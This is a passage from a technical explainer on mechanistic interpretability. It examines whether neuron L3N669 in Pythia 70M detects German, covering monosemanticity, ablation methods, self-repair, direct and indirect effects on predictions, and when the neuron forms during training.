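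L3N669 is also deeper in its network, where earlier MLP layers may already have joined fragments into whole words. It plausibly detects German by computing a weighted sum of evidence, which would fit the result with scrambled words, but Gibson's results don't establish this.

### Whether each neuron has only one meaning

Gurnee and colleagues think their context neurons are monosemantic. Their main evidence is the neurons' recorded activations on every token and the finding that removing a neuron mostly harms the model's performance on text in that neuron's context.

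The model's weights provide some indirect evidence that context neurons respond to language alone. In an idealised model of superposition, a neuron that serves many features has large input weights and a strongly negative bias, so it stays off unless its input closely matches one of them. When Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the size of each neuron's input weights by its bias, the early layers stood out. They estimate that the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest. Most context neurons are in the middle layers, and L3N669 is in the fourth layer of six. But this statistic describes whole layers, and a layer with less superposition could still contain a polysemantic neuron.

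Gurnee and colleagues also say that proving monosemanticity is extremely difficult. One reason is that the answer depends on what counts as French, which might or might not include French names in English text, borrowed words such as "déjà vu", or a menu that gives each dish in two languages. If the neuron fires on "Marseille" in an English sentence, a researcher could say that it has two meanings, French text and things connected with France, or that it has a single meaning, "associated with French", for which English has no convenient word.

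A similar problem arose with neurons that seemed to respond to the names of particular kinds of athlete. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each token in the vocabulary and found that most of these neurons responded to a sport in general, including its players. The neuron that seemed to detect hockey players was better described as a Canadian neuron. The probing dataset contained only people's names, so it could not reveal these broader patterns.

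The other reason is that sampling can miss a rare second feature that activates the neuron. A feature that occurs once in ten million tokens has about a 90 percent chance of being absent from a random sample of one million. Looking at the strongest activations won't reveal it if it activates the neuron less strongly than ordinary French does. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend searching by hand through kinds of text where little French should appear.

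A balanced test can miss a neuron's second meaning even if that meaning isn't rare. Half of the tokens in the German–English test were German, but suppose that German makes up 1 percent of ordinary text, which is probably too high for the Pile, and that L3N669 exceeds the probe's threshold on 97 percent of German tokens and 3 percent of all others. In 10,000 tokens, it would exceed the threshold on 97 German tokens and 297 others, so about three-quarters of its detections would be wrong. Most of these errors might be weak activations with little effect on the model, but some might be a consistent response to something else. An F1 score from a balanced test can't distinguish the two.

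### Neurons and directions

Some researchers doubt that the neuron is the right unit to study in the first place. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, argue for features that can point in any direction in the space of activations. Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the vector x of a layer's activations as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ measures how strongly that direction is present. Training pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, so only a few directions describe any one token. A neuron is the special case in which dᵢ has a single nonzero entry.

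"Towards Monosemanticity" describes autoencoders trained on the activations of a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, which was trained on the Pile. One direction they found responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which this direction was active. That share rose from 25 percent at the weakest activations to 98 percent at the strongest. This breakdown is more informative than an F1 score from a balanced test because it uses text in its natural proportions and separates weak activations from strong ones.

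No single neuron in the model matched this direction. At least 27 neurons contributed substantially to it, and the one whose activations correlated with it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. These languages do share a neuron, which Bricken and colleagues find natural because a text is rarely in two of them at once.

Bricken and colleagues also argue that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, because this reduces loss. In their example, a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the network predicts perfectly when that feature is present and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the network always splits its prediction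 between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The result changes when one feature is much more common than the others. For example, the four features could be languages, with English making up 70 percent of the text and German, French and Spanish 10 percent each. The same calculation then gives a loss of 0.62 for a neuron that responds only to German and 0.33 for one that responds to every language except English. The network's loss is lowest when its one neuron detects non-English text in general, much like the mixed-language neuron that Bricken and colleagues found.

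L3N669's score of 0.97 doesn't rule out that it is a neuron of this type, because English was the only other language in the test. But a model with more neurons can make finer distinctions, and Pythia 70M has 24 times as many as the one-layer model. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the Pythia models that separate French from eight other European languages. Bricken and colleagues themselves accept that some features may align with single neurons.

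Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, offer an experimental test for such questions. They look for a double dissociation, in which removing one part of a network harms one function but spares another, and removing a different part does the reverse. In small recurrent networks trained on several tasks, the result depended on the activation function. With softplus, a smooth function similar to ReLU, sorting individual units by task gave a dissociation score of 0.59, and the best rotation of the activations gave 0.73. With tanh, which levels off at both ends, individual units scored 0.00 and the best rotation 0.37. The tanh networks therefore kept the tasks partly separate, but searching through single units would not have shown this.

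GELU is much more like softplus than tanh, so some functions in Pythia plausibly align with individual neurons. But Saha and colleagues also report that language models represent syntax and meaning in separate subspaces while using many of the same units for both. They did not test language identity. For German, one could compare the effect of removing L3N669 with that of removing the best German direction in all of layer 3. If removing the direction damaged German much more than removing the neuron did, and English no more, L3N669 would be only part of the model's representation of German.

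Pythia 70M itself also shows some evidence of a German direction. In an informal experiment in 2023, a researcher trained a sparse autoencoder with about 2,000 directions on the residual stream after layer 2, which is where L3N669 gets its input. One of the directions seemed to respond to German. The model may therefore represent German as a direction by that point, and L3N669 may respond to that direction through its input weights u. If so, the two views would be compatible, since German would be both a direction in the residual stream and a neuron in the MLP. Measuring the angle between the direction and u would be a simple test.

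The evidence for this German feature is thin, though. The examples were only 25 tokens long, and the feature was active mostly on tokens that were clearly part of German words, so it could be detecting German spellings rather than the language of the passage.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, show that a word's form can easily mislead this kind of analysis. They compared the neurons active on 407 English words with several meanings, such as "bank", in nine models, including three from the Pythia suite. Two uses of the same word with different meanings shared more neuron activity than two different words with the same meaning. For neurons that standard measures flag as polysemantic, about 57 percent of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word form, so many of those neurons may be responding to one word rather than to two unrelated concepts.

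Sparse autoencoders did not remove the problem. In GPT-2 and Pythia 410M, 18 to 36 percent of their active features failed to distinguish between meanings of the same word. One GPT-2 feature's automatic label described intensifying adjectives and adverbs, but the feature responded to 232 different ambiguous words and was active on almost half of all inputs. A feature that appears to detect German therefore needs the same check as a neuron, to see whether it also responds to other things.

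Ait Hou and Hwa studied word meanings within English, but their comparison would also work across languages. For example, "war" and "hat" are English words that are also German for "was" and "has". A neuron that detects word forms would respond equally to these tokens in German and English passages, while one that detects German would respond to them only in German passages. L3N669 has passed a rough version of this test, since it accurately classified single tokens that included many that look the same in both languages.

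## How much loss rises when the neuron is removed

A neuron can detect German as accurately as L3N669 does without having any influence on the model's predictions. To measure that influence, researchers use ablation. They replace the neuron's activation with a fixed value, let the later layers run as usual, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The usual figure is the relative increase in loss:

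relative increase = (ablated loss − normal loss) / normal loss

Researchers calculate the percentage increase in loss on text in the language the neuron detects and, as a control, on other text. For example, if removing a French neuron raised the loss from 3.00 to 3.24 on French passages and from 2.500 to 2.505 on English ones (invented numbers), the increases would be 8 percent and 0.2 percent.

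### Detection and use

Ablating a neuron changes one number at each position in the text. If the loss then changes, some later computation must have depended on that number. A probe can't show this, because researchers train it separately and the model's later layers may not use the signal it detects.

Removing a neuron that detects a language often has little effect on loss. Quirke and colleagues ablated each of their 229 German detectors and found that most ablations had no noticeable effect on either German or English loss. They repeated the ablations at checkpoints throughout training, so the result can't be explained only by the many neurons that had stopped detecting German by the end.

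Gurnee and colleagues had a similar result with neurons that respond to facts about people, such as their gender or occupation. Ablating these neurons one at a time barely affected how well the model classified people by the same facts. They suggest that earlier layers may already have computed the fact, so that the neurons merely respond to it, or that other neurons may carry the same information. A rise in loss is therefore good evidence that the model uses a neuron, but the lack of a rise is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

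### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Gurnee and colleagues set the neuron to 0 on every token of every passage. This removes the neuron's contribution to the residual stream, a × v. But 0 may not be the neuron's normal value when its feature is absent. Suppose a neuron had an activation of 1.0 on English text and 3.0 on German. Later layers would have adapted during training to always receiving at least 1.0 × v. Setting the neuron to 0 would remove that too, which could damage predictions in every language.

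Quirke and colleagues instead fixed each neuron at its mean activation on English text. In the same example, this would lower the German activation from 3.0 to 1.0, removing the part that varies with language while keeping the constant part.

Zero ablation and mean ablation probably have similar effects on a real language neuron, because the neuron is mostly inactive on other text and so its mean activation on that text is close to zero. If L3N669 averaged 2.5 on German and 0.1 on English (again, invented numbers), zero ablation would change its average contribution to German text by 2.5 × v and mean ablation by 2.4 × v.

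Checking that English loss stays the same when a French neuron is set to 0 is an easier control to pass than it looks. The neuron is already close to 0 on most English text, so setting it to 0 there changes almost nothing, however the later layers use it. If English loss does stay the same, the neuron's occasional activations on French names in English text must matter little on average. But that result doesn't explain why French loss rises. Later layers could be missing information about the language, or changing a strongly active neuron could simply disrupt them.

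A better control is another neuron that is active in the same language. Quirke and colleagues also fixed each of the other German detectors at its English mean, and for most of them this did little harm. Giving a German detector an English value is therefore not harmful in itself. The comparison is imperfect because some of those neurons may have weaker activations or smaller output weights than L3N669, in which case ablating them disturbs the model less.

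### The size of the effect

In Pythia 70M, Gurnee and colleagues found that ablating one French neuron raised loss on French passages by an average of 8 percent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one neuron raised it by only 0.2 percent. Loss in other contexts barely changed. Quirke and colleagues found that ablating L3N669 raised loss on German text by more than 10 percent in the fully trained 70M model. The difference between 8 and 10 percent doesn't show which ablation method raises loss more, because the experiments also used different neurons and languages.

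Percentage increases in loss are hard to interpret because loss is a logarithm. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is more intuitive. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. If loss rises from 3.00 to 3.24 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms), perplexity rises 27 percent, from 20.1 to 25.5. The table shows the conversion for two hypothetical starting losses.

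| Relative increase in loss | New loss, starting from 3.00 | Increase in perplexity | New loss, starting from 2.00 | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.006 | 0.6% | 2.004 | 0.4% |
| 8% | 3.24 | 27% | 2.16 | 17% |
| 10% | 3.30 | 35% | 2.20 | 22% |

The same percentage increase in loss is a smaller increase in nats for a model that starts with a lower loss. Larger models generally start with a lower loss, so the gap between the two Pythia models is probably somewhat wider in nats than in percentages.

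The average also doesn't show how the increase in loss is spread across tokens. An average rise of 0.24 nats could mean that loss rises slightly on every token, or that it rises by 4.8 nats on one token in twenty and stays the same on the rest.

The larger model has about 43 times as many MLP neurons as the smaller one, and removing one neuron has about one-fortieth of the effect. Two models are too few to establish that a neuron's importance falls in proportion to the number of neurons. The loss increases of 8 percent and 0.2 percent are also rounded, so the true ratio between them could be anywhere from 30 to 57. The larger model also has about 99 times as many parameters and more than five times as many layers, and either difference could matter more than the neuron count. Gurnee and colleagues probed five Pythia models of intermediate size, and running the same ablation on each of those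 would test the pattern much better.

### Damage caused by the replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can raise loss. Deletion removes information that the component carried. Spoofing inserts false information, either because the replacement value is typical of a different input or because it conflicts with the rest of the network.

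In the simplest example, a component carries the only information about which of two equally likely inputs the model has received. Without that information, the model can at best assign each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model assigns the wrong answer a probability of one, and the loss is infinite.

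To fix this, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on attention heads and whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Small, using sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage from the usual methods was spoofing. The share may be smaller for a single neuron, because its replacement is one number rather than a long vector, which leaves less room for improvement.

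Spoofing is a particular concern for language neurons, because a value typical of English is false information in a German passage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to measure this. They take pairs of prompts with opposite answers and place every possible replacement value v on a scale:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and Δ is its activation on the other prompt minus its activation on this one. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it favours neither answer, and at λ = −1 it has its value from the other prompt.

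The same scale works for language if averages replace matched prompts. With the invented averages of 2.5 for German and 0.1 for English, m is 1.3 and Δ is −2.4 for a German passage. Fixing the neuron at its English mean gives λ = −1, and setting it to zero gives about −1.08. Both ablations are therefore closer to swapping German for English than to removing information about the language, which would require fixing the neuron near 1.3. This false signal may cause some of the 8 and 10 percent increases in loss.

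If the test text were all German, replacing L3N669's activation with the constant that gives the lowest loss could make the neuron look useless. The neuron is active on most German tokens, so the best constant would probably be close to its usual value on German text. The loss would then hardly rise, because the constant would supply the information the neuron normally carries. A fair test would need one constant for a mixture of languages.

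Spoofing, which here means giving the neuron an English value on German text, affects how much the loss rises more than what the rise means. If changing this one neuron makes German predictions worse, later layers must be sensitive to it.

Studies that compare ablation methods suggest that whether a neuron is set to zero or to its mean often matters less than whether it is set to a constant or to a random value. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, ablated a randomly chosen half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B. Loss rose from 1.89 to 2.49 when the neurons were set to zero, to 2.43 when they were set to their means, and to 2.35 when they were set to their most common values. Replacing their activations with ones taken from random or unrelated text raised it to between 4.52 and 5.88. Most attention neurons have activations centred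 on zero, which helps explain why the three constants gave similar results.

For components larger than a neuron, replacing the output with zeros can still harm performance more than replacing it with an average. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a pruned model had to keep more attention heads and MLPs to perform well when the missing ones were replaced with zeros rather than averages. The usual explanation is that zeros put later layers in states they do not normally reach.

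Replacing a neuron's activation with an ordinary value can still produce an unnatural state, because the other neurons in its layer keep their original values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two numbers whose natural values fill a circle of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle. Likewise, 0.1 is a normal activation for a German neuron, but perhaps never occurs in the middle of a German speech while every other neuron in the layer has its German value.

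Grant and colleagues argue that such states are harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part, but misleading if they activate pathways the model never uses on real text. In that case, a rise in loss would not be evidence that the model normally uses the neuron.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) looked for this problem in several models, including Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B. After each intervention, they forced later neurons back into the range seen on natural prompts and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range.

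This is reassuring, but it is not a test of ablation. Liu and Chen's interventions were meant to switch the model from one answer to another, such as from "is" to "are", not to damage its predictions. Their method is also unreliable when each later neuron stays within its normal range and only their combination is unusual, which could easily happen when a single German-detecting neuron is set to a value it would have on English text.

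### Compensation by later layers

Ablation can also understate a neuron's contribution, because later parts of the network may make up for some of the damage. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this self-repair for attention heads in several model families, including Pythia. They compared what a head adds directly to the correct token's logit (its score before the softmax) with how far that logit falls when the head's output is replaced. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair.

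On a million tokens of the Pile, self-repair occurred for many heads, especially in later layers, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and larger than the head's original contribution on another.

Part of it comes from the normalising step before the output, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a component often makes the stream shorter, so the divisor falls to S′ and everything that remains grows. The correct token's logit changes by

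(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

For example, suppose the original logit is 10, the component contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the 2 percent rescaling offsets more than a third of the drop. But the rescaling also enlarges the logits of competing tokens, so the improvement in cross-entropy loss may be smaller.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this step could account for about 30 percent of self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues estimate at most 4.5 percent in their experiments. The difference may be due to the type of intervention, since removing a neuron often shortens the residual stream, while giving it the opposite value doesn't necessarily do so.

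The rest comes from later components whose output depends on the ablated one. Researchers usually describe some of these as backups that become active only when the main component fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that they are better described as counterweights, which always oppose the main component but do so less when its signal weakens.

A single ablation cannot distinguish a backup from a counterweight, because in either case the later component should contribute more afterwards. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied λ in small steps, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that were judging statements true or false. A backup that switches on should show little change at first and then a sudden rise. Most of the later units instead responded roughly linearly, as a counterweight would. Of the 81 units tested, 52 opposed the main neurons' signal, 16 reinforced it, and 13 had no clear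 response. These units were chosen for their connection with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for language detection.

Removing a component can have a small effect because other components compensate for its loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attention heads in GPT-2 Small that help the model choose the right name to finish a sentence. Removing all three reduces the correct name's lead of 2.57 over the wrong one by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

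The two layers after L3N669 could similarly repair some of the damage from removing it. But Quirke and colleagues found that the changes in those layers made German predictions worse on average, so any repair was smaller than the damage they passed on.

Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main component. Suppose that ablating a second German neuron raised German loss by 0.01 nats in the intact model but by 0.08 nats with L3N669 fixed at its English mean. The second neuron would be a backup, even though ablating it alone barely changed the loss. Any of the other German detectors that survive to the end of training could be backups of this kind, and ablating them one at a time would not reveal it.

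## How the neuron changes the model's predictions

When L3N669 is active, it makes common German tokens more likely. Quirke and colleagues found that this effect only partly explains why removing the neuron raises the model's loss on German text. The neuron also changes what the two layers after it compute, and some of those computations complete German words and phrases.

### Separating the two effects

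L3N669 adds a × v to the residual stream. This vector stays in the stream until the end of the network, where the model converts the stream into one logit per token. Its influence along this path is the direct effect. Layers 4 and 5 also read the stream, so their outputs depend on a × v, and the influence that passes through them is the indirect effect. The terms come from causal inference, and *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) explains how to apply them to language models.

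Let a be the neuron's normal activation and a′ its mean activation on English text. Let L(a) be everything that layers 4 and 5 add to the stream when the neuron has activation a, and let R be the rest of the stream. The final vector is then

r = R + a × v + L(a)

Ordinary ablation changes a to a′ in both places. To change it in only one, Quirke and colleagues ran the model twice.

To measure the direct effect, the researchers first ran the model normally and saved the activations of every component after the neuron. They then ran it again with L3N669 fixed at a′, but replaced the later components' activations with the saved ones. The final vector was R + a′ × v + L(a), so any rise in loss came from the direct path alone.

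For the indirect effect, they fixed the neuron at its English value, a′, in the first run and saved the resulting activations in later layers. In the second run, they left the neuron at its original value, a, and inserted the saved activations, which gave R + a × v + L(a′). Layers 4 and 5 then behaved as if the neuron had its English value, while the neuron's direct contribution to the final output stayed the same.

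The neuron directly affects a prediction only through its activation at the current token. Its activations on earlier tokens can affect the prediction indirectly, but only if attention in layer 4 or 5 carries information forward from them.

The two changes to r add up exactly to the change from ordinary ablation, but the two increases in loss generally do not add up to the total increase, because the model normalises r and then applies a softmax, both of which are nonlinear.

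On German text, both effects raised the loss substantially in the trained model, so the later layers did not cancel the direct effect the way they can in self-repair. In a minimal example of cancellation from McGrath and colleagues, an output y is the sum of x and a later component f(x). If f(x) = −x, then y is always zero, so changing x has a direct effect on y but no total effect. They found partial cancellation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. When they replaced the output of an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70 percent of the drop in the top token's logit. Those experiments replaced whole layers on prompts that tested factual recall, so they don't predict what a single German neuron will do.

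### The direct effect: common German tokens

The model computes a token's logit by multiplying the final vector by that token's column in the unembedding matrix, a table of weights with one column per token. The same multiplication can be applied to the neuron's output weights alone:

DLA(t) = v · U(t)

where U(t) is the column for token t. This is direct logit attribution, and it gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. A positive number means that a higher activation raises the token's logit. The neuron's actual contribution is a × DLA(t), divided by the scale factor from the final normalising step. (The learned weights in that step can be folded into U.) McGrath and colleagues show that such a calculation matches the direct effect if the scale factor stays at its normal value.

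The method needs only the model's weights, not any text. Gurnee and colleagues used it on neurons that fire on the punctuation at the end of a sentence, and found that these neurons raise the logits of most capitalised tokens and lower those of most lowercase ones. The lowercase tokens whose logits increased most included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the same neurons also help to predict web addresses, where a lowercase name follows a full stop.

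To measure L3N669's effect on predictions, Quirke and colleagues took the 200 most frequent tokens in the German parliamentary text and the 200 most frequent in the English, leaving out numbers and punctuation. They dropped tokens that were frequent in both languages, leaving 188 for each language. The neuron strongly boosted the German tokens on average, while its average effect on the English ones was close to zero.

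The gap between the two averages matters more than either one, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. If the neuron raises a German token's logit by 1 and does not change an English token's logit, the odds of the German token against the English one increase by a factor of e, or about 2.7. English tokens therefore become less likely in German text even though the neuron does not lower their logits.

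Because v is fixed, the neuron's direct effect is to push the logits in the same proportions at every position, whatever the preceding words are. It can make "der", "die" and "und" more likely than "the" and "and", but it cannot favour "der" in one sentence and "die" in the next. In effect, it shifts predictions towards the overall word frequencies of German. This probably helps most where the rest of the model provides little information about the next word.

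Some of the 188 tokens in the average could be exceptions like "amazon", and the average leaves out the rare tokens that make up most of the vocabulary. It is good evidence that the neuron favours common German words, but not that it favours every German token.

### The indirect effect: contextual trigrams

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, so a trigram has three. Quirke and colleagues call a sequence a contextual n-gram if later layers recognise and continue it only when the German neuron is active. They write that one role of the neuron is to "unlock" these sequences.

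To find examples, they searched German text for tokens whose loss rose sharply through the indirect effect when they ablated L3N669. They then kept the cases that met three conditions:

- the total rise in loss was large;
- the loss was low with the neuron intact, so the model normally predicted the token well;
- the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect.

The model's prediction of a token that meets these conditions might still depend on more than the two tokens before it, such as a longer phrase or the subject of the debate. So the researchers also tested each trigram after randomly chosen German tokens, which removed any longer phrase or topic but left plenty of evidence that the text was German. They kept the 189 trigrams that still depended on the neuron.

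In the fully trained model, ablating L3N669 more than doubled the loss on these trigrams, and nearly all of the increase was indirect. The indirect effect dominates partly because the researchers had selected for a large one. But the random prompts show that the effect also occurs outside the sentences in which the researchers first found it.

Doubling the loss on a token squares its probability, so a probability of 0.6 falls to 0.36 and one of 0.3 falls to 0.09. This is a large effect, but it does not by itself show that the model stops completing the trigram. "Only when the neuron is active" describes an ideal case, and many of the 189 trigrams may depend on the neuron only partly.

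### A worked example

Quirke and colleagues do not print individual trigrams, so this example is invented. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Vorschlag", German for "proposal", into "Vor", "sch" and "lag", and the model has just read "Vor" and "sch". In English text, "ool" or "edule" would more often follow "sch".

Suppose a neuron in layer 4 detects this pair. Its input is the sum of four parts:

- 1.5 because the current token is "sch";
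- 1.5 because an attention head has moved information about "Vor" to this position;
- 0.8 times the activation of L3N669;
- a bias of −3.

With L3N669 at 2.5, its invented German average from earlier, the detector's input is 1.5 + 1.5 + 2.0 − 3 = 2.0, and its activation is GELU(2.0) = 1.95. With L3N669 at its English average of 0.1, the input is only 0.08 and the activation is 0.04. L3N669 only adds to the detector's input, but it acts as a gate because the bias keeps the two tokens alone from pushing the detector above its threshold.

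Let each unit of the detector's activation add 0.6 to the logit of "lag", and each unit of L3N669's activation add 0.05 directly. If "lag" normally has a probability of 0.50 and no other logit changes, the four possible runs give:

| Run | L3N669's value on the direct path | L3N669's value as seen by later layers | Probability of "lag" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
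| Direct effect only | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Indirect effect only | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| Ordinary ablation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.52 |

The direct effect raises the loss by 0.06 and the indirect effect by 0.73. Their sum, 0.79, is slightly less than the 0.82 from ordinary ablation. This trigram would meet all three selection conditions. The probability of "lag" stays well above zero even when the detector is inactive, because other parts of the model also raise it.

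Treating the detector as a single neuron is a simplification. Quirke and colleagues describe neurons in the later layers that detect these n-grams, but note that the n-grams do not correspond to individual neurons. A detector for "Vor" and "sch" would more likely be a combination of several neurons, each of which also responds to other sequences, like the three neurons that together detect "social security".

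### How much of German prediction works this way

The 189 trigrams show that the mechanism exists but not how common it is, because Quirke and colleagues picked them for their dependence on the neuron. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and make no claim about n-grams in general.

It is not known how often tokens that complete a contextual trigram occur in ordinary German. Suppose ablating the neuron raises the average loss on German text by 0.30 nats, and raises the loss on these tokens by 2 nats each. If they make up 5 percent of German text, they account for 0.10 nats of the average increase, or a third of it. If they make up 1 percent, they account for only 0.02 nats. A random sample of German trigrams, weighted by frequency, would show which percentage is closer to the true one.

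The large indirect effect on ordinary German text includes everything that layers 4 and 5 do differently, so it doesn't fill this gap. Completing trigrams may be only one part of that effect. These layers could also use the German signal to choose between grammatical endings or to boost common German tokens a second time. Quirke and colleagues are confident that contextual n-grams are an important function of the neuron, but not that they are its only indirect function. They suggest trying to prove that the boost to common tokens and the n-grams together explain the whole effect, which nobody had done when they wrote.

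### Why the model might gate its trigrams

It isn't clear why the model would need the neuron to complete "Vorschlag", since "Vor" followed by "sch" is already strong evidence of German, and early in training the model predicted the 189 trigrams without relying on L3N669. Quirke and colleagues conjecture that the gate reduces interference. Because n-grams share neurons through superposition, unrelated text can partly activate a detector. If the detector also requires the German neuron to be active, text in other languages is less likely to activate it.

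The table illustrates how this could work by comparing the invented detector with an ungated version that has a bias of −1 and no input from L3N669. The "partial match" is any phrase that supplies 1.5 units, half the 3.0 that "Vor" and "sch" supply together.

| Text | Ungated activation | Gated activation |
|---|---|---|
| "Vor" + "sch" in German | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Partial match in English | 0.35 | −0.11 |
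| Partial match in German | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The gate removes the false activation in English and leaves the correct detection as strong as before, but it doesn't affect partial matches in German. If the conjecture is right, most of the benefit should appear in text that isn't German, and the loss on German trigrams would show little of it.

Gurnee and colleagues' account of n-grams partly supports the conjecture and partly weakens it. They argue that phrases suit superposition partly because a neuron can detect a phrase from just two clear signals, the current token and the previous one. This leaves a wide gap between real and false activations, so a gate might have little left to fix. But every compound-word neuron they found had higher recall than precision, so false activations were a bigger problem than missed phrases. They also note that a detector may need a wider gap than a probe does,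 because a probe only has to separate real activations from false ones, while any false activation that reaches later computation adds noise to it.

Engineers have since built gates of this kind into language models on purpose. *Tensorizing Engram* (2026) describes a transformer with a separate memory for n-grams. At each position, the model compares its current hidden state h with a key vector k from the memory, normalises both, and computes

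α = (h · k) / √d and g = σ(sign(α) × √|α|)

where d is the length of the vectors and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the retrieved memory by g. An α of 4 gives a gate of 0.88, and an α of −4 gives 0.12, so memory that fits the context poorly has less influence. In a related design, *Lngram* (2026) reports that the gate opened most at "Great" in "Alexander the Great" and at "Wales" in "The Princess of Wales", but only to about 0.085 and 0.077. It worked as a dimmer more than a switch, which is also a plausible description of L3N669. These designs show that context can usefully control n-gram memory. They are not evidence about Pythia 70M, where no one designed the gate and its purpose is the very thing in question.

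A researcher could test the conjecture by running English text while giving layers 4 and 5 the activations they would have if L3N669 were at its usual German value. The direct path would be left unchanged so that the boost to German tokens doesn't confuse the result. If the neuron's gating normally prevents interference, German n-gram detectors should start to fire on English phrases that partly match them, and the loss should rise mainly on the tokens that follow. An even rise across all tokens would instead suggest that the later layers had begun to treat the text as German.

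Another prediction is that n-grams whose detectors share the most neurons with other sequences should depend most on L3N669 as a gate, while those whose detectors share few should hardly need it. Checking this would require a sample that includes trigrams the neuron doesn't affect, but the selection of the 189 excluded them.

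## How language neurons form during training

The neuron L3N669 could detect German long before the rest of the model came to depend on it. Quirke and colleagues found this by testing the checkpoints that EleutherAI saved while training Pythia 70M. When the neuron was already detecting German accurately, removing it raised German loss by less than half a percent. The effect of removing it then kept growing for tens of thousands of training steps.

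### Dating the checkpoints

Quirke and colleagues number the checkpoints but do not give their training steps, which are very unevenly spaced. The first ten after the untrained model double from step 1 to step 512, as Biderman and colleagues describe, and the rest come every 1,000 steps. If checkpoint 0 is the untrained model, checkpoint 10 is step 512, checkpoint 11 is step 1,000 and checkpoint 20 is step 10,000.

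This conversion is an inference. Quirke and colleagues used the software library TransformerLens, which can load a checkpoint by its place in the list or by its step, according to the documentation of its *transformer_lens.loading_from_pretrained* module. The numbering is different on the model's own web page, EleutherAI's *pythia 70m*, where the "third" checkpoint is the model at step 3,000, so checkpoint 10 would be step 10,000. The early release of Pythia that Gurnee and colleagues used also lacked the extra checkpoints from the first 512 steps, and Quirke and colleagues describe their model as the same one.

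Checkpoint 10 is much more likely to be step 512 than step 10,000, judging by when the model improved in general. Quirke and colleagues saw the loss on both English and German fall steeply around checkpoint 10. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) dates a similar change in Pythia 1B to between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, when the model's accuracy at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair of English sentences rose from chance to more than 90 percent. Each training step covers 2,097,152 tokens, so this was roughly between steps 64 and 2,000. Step 10,000 comes much later, at 21 billion tokens.

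| Checkpoint | Probable step | Tokens read (billions) | What Quirke and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 1.1 | Loss falls steeply on English, German and the German trigrams; many German detectors appear |
| 13 | 3,000 | 6.3 | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.9 |
| 15 | 5,000 | 10.5 | Most of the other detectors have lost much of their accuracy |
| 20 | 10,000 | 21 | Ablating L3N669 raises German loss by 0.4 percent |
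| 30 | 20,000 | 42 | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.97; the trigrams begin to depend on it |
| 100 | 90,000 | 189 | Ablating L3N669 raises German loss by more than 10 percent |
| 153 | 143,000 | 300 | Ablating L3N669 more than doubles the loss on the trigrams |

If the other count is right, checkpoints 13 to 100 fall 10,000 steps later and the early jump comes after about 21 billion tokens instead of 1.1 billion, but the order of events stays the same.

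### Detection first, reliance later

The model began to recognise German after training on very little of it. At step 512 it had trained on about 1.1 billion tokens, of which about 8 million came from the European Parliament. If the 21 languages had equal shares of the Parliament text, about 370,000 of its tokens were German. The real share was probably larger, and the web text would have added more German.

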